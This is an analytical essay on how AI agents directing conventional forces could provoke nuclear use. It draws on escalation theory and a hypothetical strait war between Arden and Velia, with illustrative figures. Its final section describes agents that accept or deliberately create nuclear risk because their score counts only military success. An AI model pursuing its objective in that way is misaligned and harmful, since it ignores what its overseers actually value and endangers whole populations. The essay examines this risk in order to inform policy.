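# How AI Agents Fighting a Conventional War Could Trigger Nuclear Use

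## How conventional wars can turn nuclear, and what battlefield AI agents do

In a conventional war, the two sides fight without nuclear weapons, but the war can turn nuclear if either side has them. Strategists have studied how this could happen since the 1950s. Armed forces have now begun to hand parts of the planning and fighting to AI agents, which are software that works toward a given goal over many steps and chooses most of those steps itself. An agent that directs only conventional forces cannot fire a nuclear weapon, but it can create a situation in which a human leader on either side decides to fire one.

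In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states are at war over a strait. One puts an AI agent in charge of its ships, drones and missiles there and tells it to win control of the water while losing as few ships as possible. The agent works out that the opponent's anti-ship missiles depend on one large coastal radar, so it jams the radar and then destroys it with cruise missiles. This is sound naval tactics, but the opponent also used that radar to watch for ballistic missiles. In the opponent's capital, officers tell their leader that they can no longer monitor a large part of the sky, that more cruise missiles are in the air, and that a nuclear strike through the gap could land in about ten minutes. The leader can launch nuclear missiles now, or wait and risk losing the missiles needed to retaliate.

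### The ladder, the threshold and the warning system

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that one or more sides regard as significant. People usually picture it as a ladder. Herman Kahn, the American strategist who made the image famous, drew one with 44 rungs in 1965, from a diplomatic crisis to all-out nuclear war. The ladder is useful because it shows that states can stop partway up, but misleading because the two sides rarely climb the same one. In the invented case, the attackers think they are on the same rung as yesterday, fighting a naval war, while the defenders think the war has jumped several rungs in 15 minutes.

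Each state's nuclear threshold is the point on its escalation ladder at which it would use nuclear weapons. Governments usually keep the threshold vague so that an opponent cannot safely approach it, and it can move during a war. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) write that it depends on declared policy, the structure and readiness of the nuclear forces, command arrangements, and doctrine. China has declared that it would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. Russia and the United States reserve the right to use them first, against a broad range of threats that includes non-nuclear ones. Being close to an opponent can raise or lower the threshold. India and Pakistan each have reason to fear fallout from a strike on the other,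 but missiles between them have such short flight times that a leader who suspects an attack has very little time to check. An agent planning a campaign cannot look up the threshold as a number, so the agent, or somebody on its behalf, has to estimate it.

The first nuclear weapon used in a conventional war could be a tactical one. Tactical nuclear weapons are built for use on or near a battlefield, against targets such as a fleet or an airfield, and usually have shorter ranges and lower yields than strategic weapons, which can reach an opponent's homeland and destroy its cities or missile silos. The distinction is loose, because a short-range missile may be able to reach a neighbouring country's capital. Some launchers, such as Russia's Iskander system, can fire short-range missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and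 the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals, in part by fielding "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars. A leader who is losing at sea might consider using a tactical weapon long before a strategic one.

The leader in the invented case faces the strategic question and relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and routines through which leaders learn of attacks and order launches. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Shanahan also describes a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks, platforms and sensors that feed into the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it. In some other nuclear-armed states, Shanahan adds, NC3 and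 ordinary military systems are even less clearly separated.

Some states keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing their own missiles once sensors report an attack and before the attacking warheads land. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos. Shanahan notes that launch on warning may leave a leader only minutes to decide, where other scenarios allow days or weeks. It also makes the sensors very important, because a state with this posture has to treat the sudden loss of a radar as possible evidence of an attack. Entanglement, the sharing of such equipment between nuclear and conventional forces, also matters here, as does use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to launch weapons before the enemy destroys them.

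### Four paths to nuclear use

Chernavskikh and Palayer follow the usual division of escalation into three kinds, based on what the acting state intended. Escalation is deliberate when the state intends it, as when a government losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into stopping. It is inadvertent when the state acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalation, as with the attack on the radar. It is accidental when a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorized act causes it, as when a faulty satellite gives a false missile warning.

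The older idea of catalytic war is that a third party deliberately starts or worsens a war between two others, for instance by sinking one side's ship and leaving evidence that points to its rival.

All four definitions depend on someone's intentions, and an agent makes it harder to know whose intentions matter. Suppose the agent in the strait had identified the radar's second job and struck it for that reason, predicting that a frightened opponent would pull its fleet back to port. Its commanders, unaware of this, would describe the result as inadvertent, even though the agent had planned to cause alarm. The event would also closely resemble catalytic war, except that the third party would be operating inside one of the two headquarters. An investigator who asked only what the two governments had intended would therefore miss the cause.

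### From decision aid to agent

Armies have used computers to sort information for decades. *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), from the US defence information centre CSIAC, distinguishes agents from those tools by their independence, since agents analyse data on their own initiative, make decisions, and act "with minimal human intervention". In practice there are steps between the two, and at each step the system has more latitude, meaning a wider range of actions it may take without asking a human.

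A system that only reports cannot act, but it can still influence what happens. If it labels the coastal radar on a map "air and surface search" and leaves out its missile-warning role, the officer who orders the strike has no reason to hesitate. Shanahan worries about this case in particular, because nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI in the conventional forces has shaped their picture of events.

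A system that recommends goes further and ranks courses of action. It might offer the commander three ways to open the strait, with the radar strike at the top. The commander still chooses, so there is a "human in the loop". Under a 2012 US Defense Department definition, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, such a weapon system requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". But the system still influences the decision through which options it includes and leaves out. Kimball warns that the options machines give commanders under pressure may neglect more creative solutions. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment, adds to the system's influence.

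The next kind of system acts unless a human "on the loop" stops it. Its latitude depends on how much time the human has for each decision. An officer with thirty seconds to veto one missile strike has real control over it, but would have little control over two hundred strikes in the same thirty seconds.

Finally, some systems act alone and are free to do anything their goals and orders do not rule out. Writing those orders is hard. Shanahan expects people to find it much easier to get an advanced agent to pursue a task than to get it to obey a prohibition.

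These labels originated with single weapons and single targets, and they fit badly when an agent runs a campaign and chooses a sequence of targets. Officers might approve attacks on a radar on Monday, a communications relay on Tuesday and a submarine pier on Wednesday, each for a good naval reason, without anyone approving the combination. A human would be in the loop for every attack, but the agent would still have wide latitude over the plan. To the opponent, the three attacks together could look like preparation for a disarming strike.

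Governments also don't agree on what key terms mean. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) describes limited clarity among states about "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "meaningful human control". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds the same problem with "autonomous weapons", the term that existing limits depend on.

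### What armed forces are doing now

The United States has published the most. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a six-page memorandum that orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". One of its seven "pace-setting projects", Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. The phrase covers everything a battlefield agent might do, but leaves open whether agents would carry out the last steps or only advise the people who do. Another project, Project Grant, aims to turn deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memorandum does not explain how, and this omission matters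 because pressure on a nuclear-armed opponent can lead to misreadings.

The strategy puts speed first. The secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users actually want. Commanders are to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute, and new contracts must allow "any lawful use", so that a developer's own usage rules cannot limit lawful military applications. These measures leave less time to find out how a new model behaves before officers start to rely on it, though they do not by themselves give an agent more latitude.

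Agent Network went into service that summer in a more limited role than the January wording allows. According to the Department of War's press release of 25 June, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project. The release states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", so by this description it makes recommendations. It is less clear how closely anyone can supervise it. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the programme said many offices were starting to deploy their own agents, and conceded that tracking every agent's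 performance is a major challenge.

Other American efforts go further toward independent action. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reported on documents that show the US Army seeking autonomous agents to hack adversaries. The Pentagon also plans a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability. That date could slip, because a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The mission statement in the memo concerns cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and does not mention agents that plan campaigns, but people will find it hard to direct large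 numbers of drones one by one.

The public evidence on China and Russia is thinner and consists largely of policy statements. Kimball describes the Chinese, Russian and American militaries as racing to add AI to conventional systems and to nuclear command and control. His claim about nuclear command and control goes further than Shanahan did a year earlier, when he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. The invented case doesn't depend on which of them is right, because its only AI runs a naval campaign. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for all relevant weapons systems to remain under human control. Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it regards human control over AI-equipped weapons as an important constraint, but it opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international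 law does not define the term. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. None of this shows how much freedom a Chinese or Russian agent would have to act on its own in a conventional campaign.

### What the human-control pledges cover

Governments have been much more willing to make promises about nuclear weapons themselves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. The number has been rising. In June 2025, Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI put it at "just over half", and India said in February 2026 that decisions on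 nuclear weapons will remain under human control.

In the best-known pledge, made jointly in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The pledge is not binding, and the Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on implementing or enforcing the principle. These powers seem to have little interest in a firmer rule. The UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight over nuclear command systems that use AI. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations record. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all the nuclear weapons states opposed the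 resolution or abstained.

The pledges would not have helped in the strait even if both sides had kept them. The attacking side made no nuclear decision, so its pledge did not apply. On the other side, a human decided whether to launch, as the pledges require. Some of the wording covers more than the launch order. In May 2026 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. That covers the information that reaches an American president, but not what an American agent does to the information that reaches another country's leader.

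One newer understanding might cover conventional operations. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rests on Bessent's account, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. How much the understanding restricts AI agents depends largely on what "launched" means. If it means only that a person must order the campaign to begin, the admiral who switched the agent on has met the requirement, and the agent can still choose the radar on its own several hours later.

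## How sensible conventional attacks can push an opponent to launch

The agent in the strait destroyed the radar to protect its own ships, and a competent naval staff might well have done the same. Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the standard account of how attacks like this can end in nuclear use. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he warned that a major conventional war could drive leaders toward decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". He developed the argument in a later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), by studying the eastern and western forces in Europe in the 1980s. In Posen's account, nuclear escalation can come as "a natural accompaniment of land, naval, or air warfare", even if nothing malfunctions and no leader wants it.

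Ordinary fighting wears down nuclear forces. A navy that hunts every submarine it hears may sink some that carry nuclear missiles, and an air force that clears a path to a bridge may also clear one to a missile base. The attackers feel safer, but the other side has fewer missiles it can count on. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself leave another less secure. Offensive doctrine makes it worse because officers who expect to win by striking early and deep will attack radars, command posts and launchers in the first days. In the fog of war, defenders can't see the reasons for these attacks. Attackers may not know everything a target does, and defenders who have just lost a radar can't see whether bombers are coming through the gap.

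James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, applies this account to AI in an essay for the Modern War Institute and finds that all of Posen's causes still apply. He also points out that rival states have no shared understanding of where AI-enabled weapons sit on the escalation ladder, which makes their use easier to misread.

### Equipment with two jobs

James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, focuses mainly on the equipment that commands nuclear weapons. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) describes "incidental attacks", in which one side hits a radar, satellite or transmitter to hamper the other's conventional operations and also damages its nuclear command system. He expects the danger to grow because precise conventional missiles, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons now threaten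 more of this equipment, and China, Russia and the United States are all developing doctrines that envision attacking it. The United States has also come to rely more on equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, and it has cut backups to save money. Acton found too little public information to say whether China and Russia have done the same.

New weapons can also turn equipment with a purely nuclear purpose into a conventional target. Boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then glide to their targets at very high speed, are largely invisible to warning radars. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. Acton reasons that if the United States deployed these weapons with conventional warheads, Russian satellites that had played no part in conventional fighting would gain a role in it, and American commanders would have a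 reason to attack them. An AI agent looking for ways to get more missiles through could find that reason on its own.

The same thing could happen in reverse. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines Russia attacking American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past defences in Europe. To Americans, he says, "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war". In *Entanglement*, the Russian analysts Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they firmly believe that any escalation would be deliberate.

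The danger of destroying a radar depends on how its owner planned to use its warnings. Acton wrote in 2019 that China seemed to be considering a launch-under-attack posture. He argued that if China adopted one, American strikes on its warning equipment could make Chinese leaders fear losing their nuclear forces unless they used them. China has since moved in that direction. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power describes large radars and infrared satellites that detect incoming missiles so that China can strike back. The foundation also finds that Chinese experts are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. It worries that this optimism could weaken the practice of waiting for two different kinds of sensor to agree.

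### What a war over Taiwan would hit

Caitlin Talmadge, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argues in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that a conventional war with the United States could give Chinese leaders reasonable grounds to fear for their nuclear deterrent. They might then see limited nuclear use as their "least-bad response". She goes through the targets in such a war in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021), her testimony to a US congressional commission.

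China's DF-21 missile comes in nuclear and conventional versions. Separate brigades operate them from separate sites, but the brigades belong to the same bases and may share roads, depots and communications. The longer-range DF-26 reportedly lets crews switch quickly between nuclear and conventional warheads, so an attack on any DF-26 launcher is an attack on a nuclear-capable one. The same shore transmitters send orders to China's attack submarines and to its submarines that carry nuclear missiles. These transmitters are large, fixed and easy to find, and disabling them would make sense in a naval battle, but doing so would also cut Beijing off from its nuclear missiles at sea. Sinking the attack submarines, which threaten American ships, would leave the missile submarines without escorts. Destroying air defences near Taiwan would open corridors that bombers could use to attack nuclear bases.

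Talmadge accepts that any one of these losses might not alarm Chinese leaders much. Several brigades of intercontinental missiles sit in the far west of the country, a long way from any fight over Taiwan. But she worries that leaders who saw all these losses at once might conclude that Washington wanted more than victory in the conventional war. She still rates the risk of Chinese nuclear use as "very low in absolute terms", though growing.

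A critic disputes even that in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), a reply to an article that Talmadge published the same year. The critic, whom Talmadge had quoted in her article, insists that the nuclear threshold in a US-Chinese war is very high, and had put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". He also objects that Talmadge assumes an immediate, full-scale American air and missile assault. *Dangerous Confidence?*, a study of Chinese strategists' views, finds that many of them share his confidence and warns that this may make them slower to spot the risks. American strategists worry more about inadvertent escalation but are more confident that a nuclear exchange could stay limited. According to the study, the two beliefs together could make a war escalate very fast.

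The critic is right that the danger Talmadge describes depends on how the United States chooses to fight. A president could keep the transmitters and the DF-26 bases off the target list, accepting some military disadvantage. If a battlefield agent is in charge of targeting, someone has to think of this restraint beforehand and include it in the agent's orders.

### Risk that neither side controls

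In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains why such a war is dangerous even when both governments are careful. He describes a threat that leaves something to chance. A threat of all-out nuclear war over a small dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A state can more credibly threaten to do something that might lead to all-out war through panic, false alarm or misunderstanding. Schelling compares this to a passenger rocking a boat, which frightens the others even though they wouldn't believe a threat to drown everyone.

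On this view, a limited war causes destruction and also raises the chance of a much larger war that neither side has chosen. Schelling pictures a "graduated series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism". Because chance decides whether each wire sets off the larger war, an army that crosses one safely has learned little about the next. Anyone who trains or judges an agent by results can be misled in the same way. If its first ten strikes on shared radars bring no nuclear response, the record will look like proof that such strikes are safe.

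Schelling also asked whether fear can feed on itself. He imagines a homeowner facing an armed burglar, where each might shoot only because the other might. He finds that if both sides know how likely the other is to attack irrationally, and both calculate correctly, fear does not gradually build. In one example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and being caught by surprise minus 0.5. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both still hold back. If that chance exceeds 50% for either side, both attack.

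Gradual spirals return when warning systems make mistakes. A government that grows more afraid will accept weaker evidence of an incoming attack, so it is more likely to respond to a false alarm. That makes it more dangerous to its opponent, which may loosen its own standard of evidence in turn. Both would be better off if they agreed to be less jumpy, but neither can inspect the rules the other will use to interpret a radar screen. For a single decision, Schelling says in a footnote that a state should compare the harm from attacking by mistake with the harm from holding back by mistake, weighting each by how likely that mistake is.

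### Three radars

The following example applies that rule to the war in the strait, using invented numbers. Suppose the attacking state, Arden, is fighting Velia, which has three coastal radars that track both ships and ballistic missiles. Velia's leader fears a disarming attack, which would destroy most of Velia's nuclear missiles on the ground. If that attack is coming and Velia waits, it loses 100 units of whatever its leader values. If no such attack is coming, Velia loses nothing by waiting. If Velia launches first, it loses 60 units either way, because Arden will retaliate.

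If *p* is the probability the leader assigns to a disarming attack being on its way, waiting has an expected loss of 100 × *p*. Launching has a loss of 60, so the leader does better to launch when *p* is above 60%. Schelling's rule gives the same threshold. Launching by mistake adds 60 to the loss and waiting by mistake adds 40, so launching is the better choice only when the odds of an attack are better than 60 to 40.

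At the start of the day, Velia's leader puts the chance that Arden is planning to disarm Velia at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Arden might hit a shared radar in an ordinary naval campaign. But Velia's analysts think each such strike is three times as likely if Arden is planning to disarm them, so each strike triples the odds.

| Event | Odds of a disarming attack | Leader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the strikes | 1 to 9 | 10% |
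| First radar destroyed | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Second radar destroyed | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Third radar destroyed | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Credible reassurance | 9 to 9 | 50% |

The third strike pushes the leader's belief past the threshold for launching. The last row shows a reassurance, such as Arden visibly sending its bombers home. Arden would be a third as likely to do this if it were planning to disarm Velia, so the reassurance cancels out one strike and brings the belief back to 50%, provided the leader hasn't launched yet.

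Attacks on nuclear forces can also lower the level of belief at which a leader should launch. If Arden sinks the submarines that guard Velia's sea-based missiles, Velia has more to lose by waiting, which is known as use-or-lose pressure. Raising the loss from waiting from 100 to 150 means the leader should launch at any belief above 40%, so the second radar is enough. If Velia's missiles could survive an attack and still retaliate, however, Velia would lose little more by waiting than by launching, and the leader would need to be almost certain before firing.

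The example's weakest assumption is that every strike counts as new evidence. If Velia's analysts decide after the first radar strike that Arden is only clearing the coast of radars, the next two strikes add little evidence, and the analysts' belief in a disarming plan may stay near 25%. That belief crosses the threshold only if the three strikes together are more than 13.5 times as likely under a disarming plan as under an ordinary campaign. A calm, well-informed staff might conclude that they aren't, but ten minutes is little time to judge this.

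### What changes when an agent picks the targets

A human staff could have made the same mistake in Arden's campaign, but an agent makes it more likely in several ways, starting with how it ranks targets. Its orders are to win control of the water and lose few ships, so it scores the three radars by how many missiles they guide toward those ships. Unless someone has added Velia's fear to that score, the agent has no extra reason to spare a radar that watches for nuclear missiles.

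Speed matters because it can leave no time for reassurance between strikes. Three strikes and one reassurance always leave the belief at 50%, but their order determines how high it rises first. If the reassurance comes after the second strike, the belief goes to 25%, 50%, 25% and 50%, and never reaches the launch threshold. If it comes last, the belief reaches 75% before falling, and a leader who launches at that point can't undo it. Human staffs tend to strike in sequence, partly because they have to plan, approve and assess each attack. An agent can hit all three radars in the same minute. This makes good military sense because the defenders have no time to react, but it also means Arden's diplomats have no chance to explain between strikes.

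Velia's leader also has to guess what Arden intends. Velia's officers have spent their careers learning how enemy admirals think, but they may have no idea how the agent thinks. If Arden's president calls to promise that there will be no more attacks on radars, the promise is useful only if the president can make the agent keep it, and Velia may doubt that. An agent could in principle be easier to predict than an admiral. Arden could publish a rule that its systems will always attack naval radars and never attack missile bases. If Velia believed this, it would learn much less about Arden's intentions from a strike on a radar. But Arden has a strong military reason to keep such rules secret.

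### Flash war and the crash of 2010

If Velia had its own agents, the exchange could get even faster. Writers on military AI use the term "flash war" for an exchange of hostile actions between automated systems that happens too fast for humans to intervene. The term comes from the "flash crash" in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index was at one point down about 9% on the day, with much of the fall coming within minutes.

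The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* compares escalation between military AI systems to a stock market crash. A large sale of stock-index futures set off high-speed trading programs, which passed the falling contracts back and forth, and human investors then sold in alarm and deepened the fall. Every seller had a sensible reason to sell. The article argues that military systems built to maximize the chance of winning could go wrong in the same way, each escalating because that is the best reply to the other's last move. It adds that the crash happened in a tightly regulated market, where the programs' behaviour should have been easier to predict than on a battlefield.

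This comparison is partly sound, because automated systems that are each doing their job can produce an outcome nobody wanted, and people who step in late can make it worse. But the market had an authority above the traders. The futures exchange in Chicago paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. No one can pause both sides of a war or undo the destruction of a radar. The article concedes that no one can impose a pause. It proposes a treaty that would make all sides' systems scale back when fighting intensifies too fast, but admits that an aggressor might learn to stay just below the trigger.

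Another difference, speed, makes the danger smaller. Trading programs act in thousandths of a second, whereas missiles take minutes to arrive and ships take hours to move. Jamming, cyberattacks, air defence and drone combat could approach market speed, but a nuclear launch still requires a human decision in every state that has promised to keep a person in charge. The crash is therefore poor evidence that machines could start a nuclear war in seconds, but better evidence that automated forces could destroy all three radars and draw a reply before either leader hears that the first has been hit.

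### Decision aids and the hunt for missiles

SIPRI's June 2025 analysis looks at two uses of AI outside nuclear forces, starting with decision aids. The Pentagon already uses AI this way. According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), AI supported intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. SIPRI worries most that these systems will leave people in the process but make it harder for them to use their own judgment. It also warns that AI may be very good at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which is a matter of physics, but much worse at judging what an enemy government intends.

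Velia's leader relies on that second kind of estimate. The figure of "three times likelier" is a guess about Arden's intentions. If Velia's decision aid put it at five instead, the leader's belief would rise from 10% to about 36% after one strike and 74% after two, crossing the line one radar strike earlier. If the system presents its result as a single percentage, the officers may never see that it depends on a guess. Automation bias makes them less likely to ask, and SIPRI notes that even officers who fully understand a system may not have time to check its work.

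SIPRI expects these errors to matter most in states that can launch within minutes, such as Russia and the United States. Countries have more time to discover a mistake if they store warheads apart from their missiles or require several people to agree to a launch. China has traditionally stored its warheads separately, though Talmadge reports that it has been holding exercises that may involve fitting them to missiles.

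The other use is autonomy in conventional weapons and sensors that can threaten nuclear forces. AI can help a military find mobile launchers and submarines, track them and guide weapons to them. A state that fears losing its missiles this way has a reason to fire early in a crisis, and its opponent may become more willing to attack them. In the example, such systems make waiting more dangerous for Velia even before anyone has hit a radar. They may also lower nuclear thresholds over time. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use.

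Even with AI, an attacker would still need a great many weapons to destroy submarines, silo fields and scattered airbases, and SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term. The smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea are more exposed. SIPRI bases its analysis mostly on a chain of reasoning about incentives and describes the subject as "relatively underexplored".

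### The case that AI calms crises

Scholars of war have long argued that states fight partly because they misjudge each other's strength and resolve. If so, better information should make war less likely. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that warnings about flash wars and inadvertent escalation often ignore this effect and that hardly anyone has tested them. Suppose Velia's AI combines satellite images, radio traffic and data from the surviving sensors, and shows that no Arden bombers have left their bases. This would have the same effect as the reassurance in the table, without Arden having to promise anything. Better information could also help on Arden's side. If its agent knew about the radars' second function, it could find another way to protect its ships, provided its goals gave it a reason to look.

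A machine may also wait longer than a frightened officer before firing. A drone can hold fire until an approaching aircraft shoots at it, because no crew dies if it is hit. CSIS adds that because wars are rare, a system that learns from past data will tend to interpret a burst of military activity as something more common, such as intelligence-gathering. If Velia's leader starts with a belief of 1% instead of 10%, the same three strikes raise it only to about 21%. This argument is stronger in peacetime than in the strait, where a war is already under way and the peacetime record is little help in predicting what Arden will do next.

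Current language models can list reasons to distrust a warning when someone asks them to, and a designer could require this before any attack. SIPRI's objection that AI lacks the capacity for doubt that has helped people recognize false alarms in past crises is therefore too sweeping. A bigger problem is that Arden's agent in the strait is patient, but the person deciding whether to launch is in Velia's capital and may be terrified. A calm agent can help by holding fire, but it makes things worse if it destroys the third radar.

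Unmanned forces might also make a war less angry. A government that loses ten drones but no people faces less public pressure to retaliate, so it can let an incident pass. But it may also send drones where it would never risk a crew, such as the waters around an opponent's missile submarines. And Velia is afraid because of what it has lost, and that loss is the same whether or not the attacking aircraft had a pilot.

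CSIS tested part of its case in 2023 with 29 people, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played the leaders of Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. Only one of the two groups of players knew how far Purple had built AI into its forces. Neither group knew that the organizers had scripted Purple to escalate in every round. The groups showed no statistically significant difference in overall strategy, the force of their response to the initial crisis, or their rating of the risk of nuclear escalation. In the last round, Purple used conventional weapons against Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases. This is close to the attack that Posen and Acton worry about, but the players kept their responses below the nuclear threshold.

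That result should lower confidence that strikes on radars lead quickly to nuclear use. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because no AI system was choosing targets and the players had time to talk. With 29 players, the game could easily have missed a real difference, and no group faced an opponent without AI. Green also had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so its players felt little of the use-or-lose pressure that drives Velia's leader.

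One difference did reach statistical significance. After the last attack, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who did not know hit back harder with conventional weapons. Both groups faced the same attacks, so the harder response came from not knowing what kind of system was behind them. Earlier in the game, 60% of the second group's choices were mid-level moves to test Purple's abilities and resolve, compared with 36% of the first group's. CSIS sees this as a possible new form of inadvertent escalation, in which a state probes a rival's AI to find out what it can do.

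## Why an agent might provoke nuclear use on purpose

Arden's agent destroyed the radars because its orders gave it no reason to consider how Velia's leader would react to the loss. Better information might not prevent such an attack. An agent that could predict Velia's fear exactly might still attack if doing so was part of the plan most likely to win, or might even choose the attack because it would frighten Velia.

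Three kinds of agent could knowingly provoke nuclear use. The first predicts that its best plan carries some risk of nuclear use and accepts that risk as a side effect. The second raises the risk deliberately, because a frightened opponent is more likely to give way. The third gets something it needs from a crisis or from nuclear use itself. Here, an agent "wants" something only in the sense that its plans score better when that thing happens, so it could do any of this without anger or malice.

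Two hypothetical cases distinguish these agents. In the first, Arden can guarantee that Velia will never use nuclear weapons, and can convince everyone of it. An agent that merely tolerates nuclear risk would keep the same plan, while one that relies on fear would need a different one. In the second, Velia offers to give up the strait before anything frightening happens. The agent that relies on fear would accept, because it would have achieved its goal, but an agent that needs a crisis would still have a reason to provoke one.

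### A gambit that scores well

Suppose Arden gives the agent ten days to open the strait and scores it only on its chance of doing so. The agent can hold its position until Velia runs short of missiles, attack steadily, or try a gambit, a move that accepts a loss or a risk to gain a better position. This gambit sacrifices several ships and badly alarms Velia. The table uses invented figures.

| Plan | Chance of opening the strait in ten days | Chance of nuclear use | Agent's score |
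|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 40% | 0.1% | 40 |
| Steady attack | 60% | 0.5% | 60 |
| Gambit | 80% | 6% | 80 |

The agent picks the gambit. It may have calculated the 6% correctly, and may even include it in its report to the staff, but the figure doesn't affect the choice because the agent's score doesn't directly count nuclear use. Nuclear use would lower the score only if it stopped Arden's ships from getting through, and the 80% already accounts for that.

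Moving from holding to the steady attack raises the chance of success by 20 points and the risk of nuclear use by 0.4 points. Moving from the steady attack to the gambit raises the chance of success by another 20 points, but it adds 5.5 points of nuclear risk, almost fourteen times as much. The agent values both moves equally because its score counts only success. Arden's government would also weigh the nuclear risk. It would prefer the steady attack to the gambit if it thought nuclear use was more than about four times as bad as winning the strait is good, and it would prefer to hold if it thought nuclear use was more than fifty times as bad. Few governments would put the ratio as low as four. The obvious fix is to add nuclear use to the agent's score, but someone would then have to decide how much it should count.

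The agent's choice depends heavily on the ten-day limit. If the steady attack has the same chance of success every day, about 9%, its chance over ten days is 60%. The gambit succeeds or fails by the third day, so its chance is 80% under any deadline of three days or more. If Arden allows twenty days, the steady attack reaches 84% and the agent prefers it, with a nuclear risk of about 1%. An officer who cuts the deadline from twenty days to ten therefore raises the risk of nuclear use from 1% to 6% without changing anything related to nuclear weapons. If the officer then cuts it to five days, the steady attack falls to 37% and the gambit's lead grows from 20 points to 43. Adding a small penalty for nuclear risk to the agent's score would then be less likely to change its choice.

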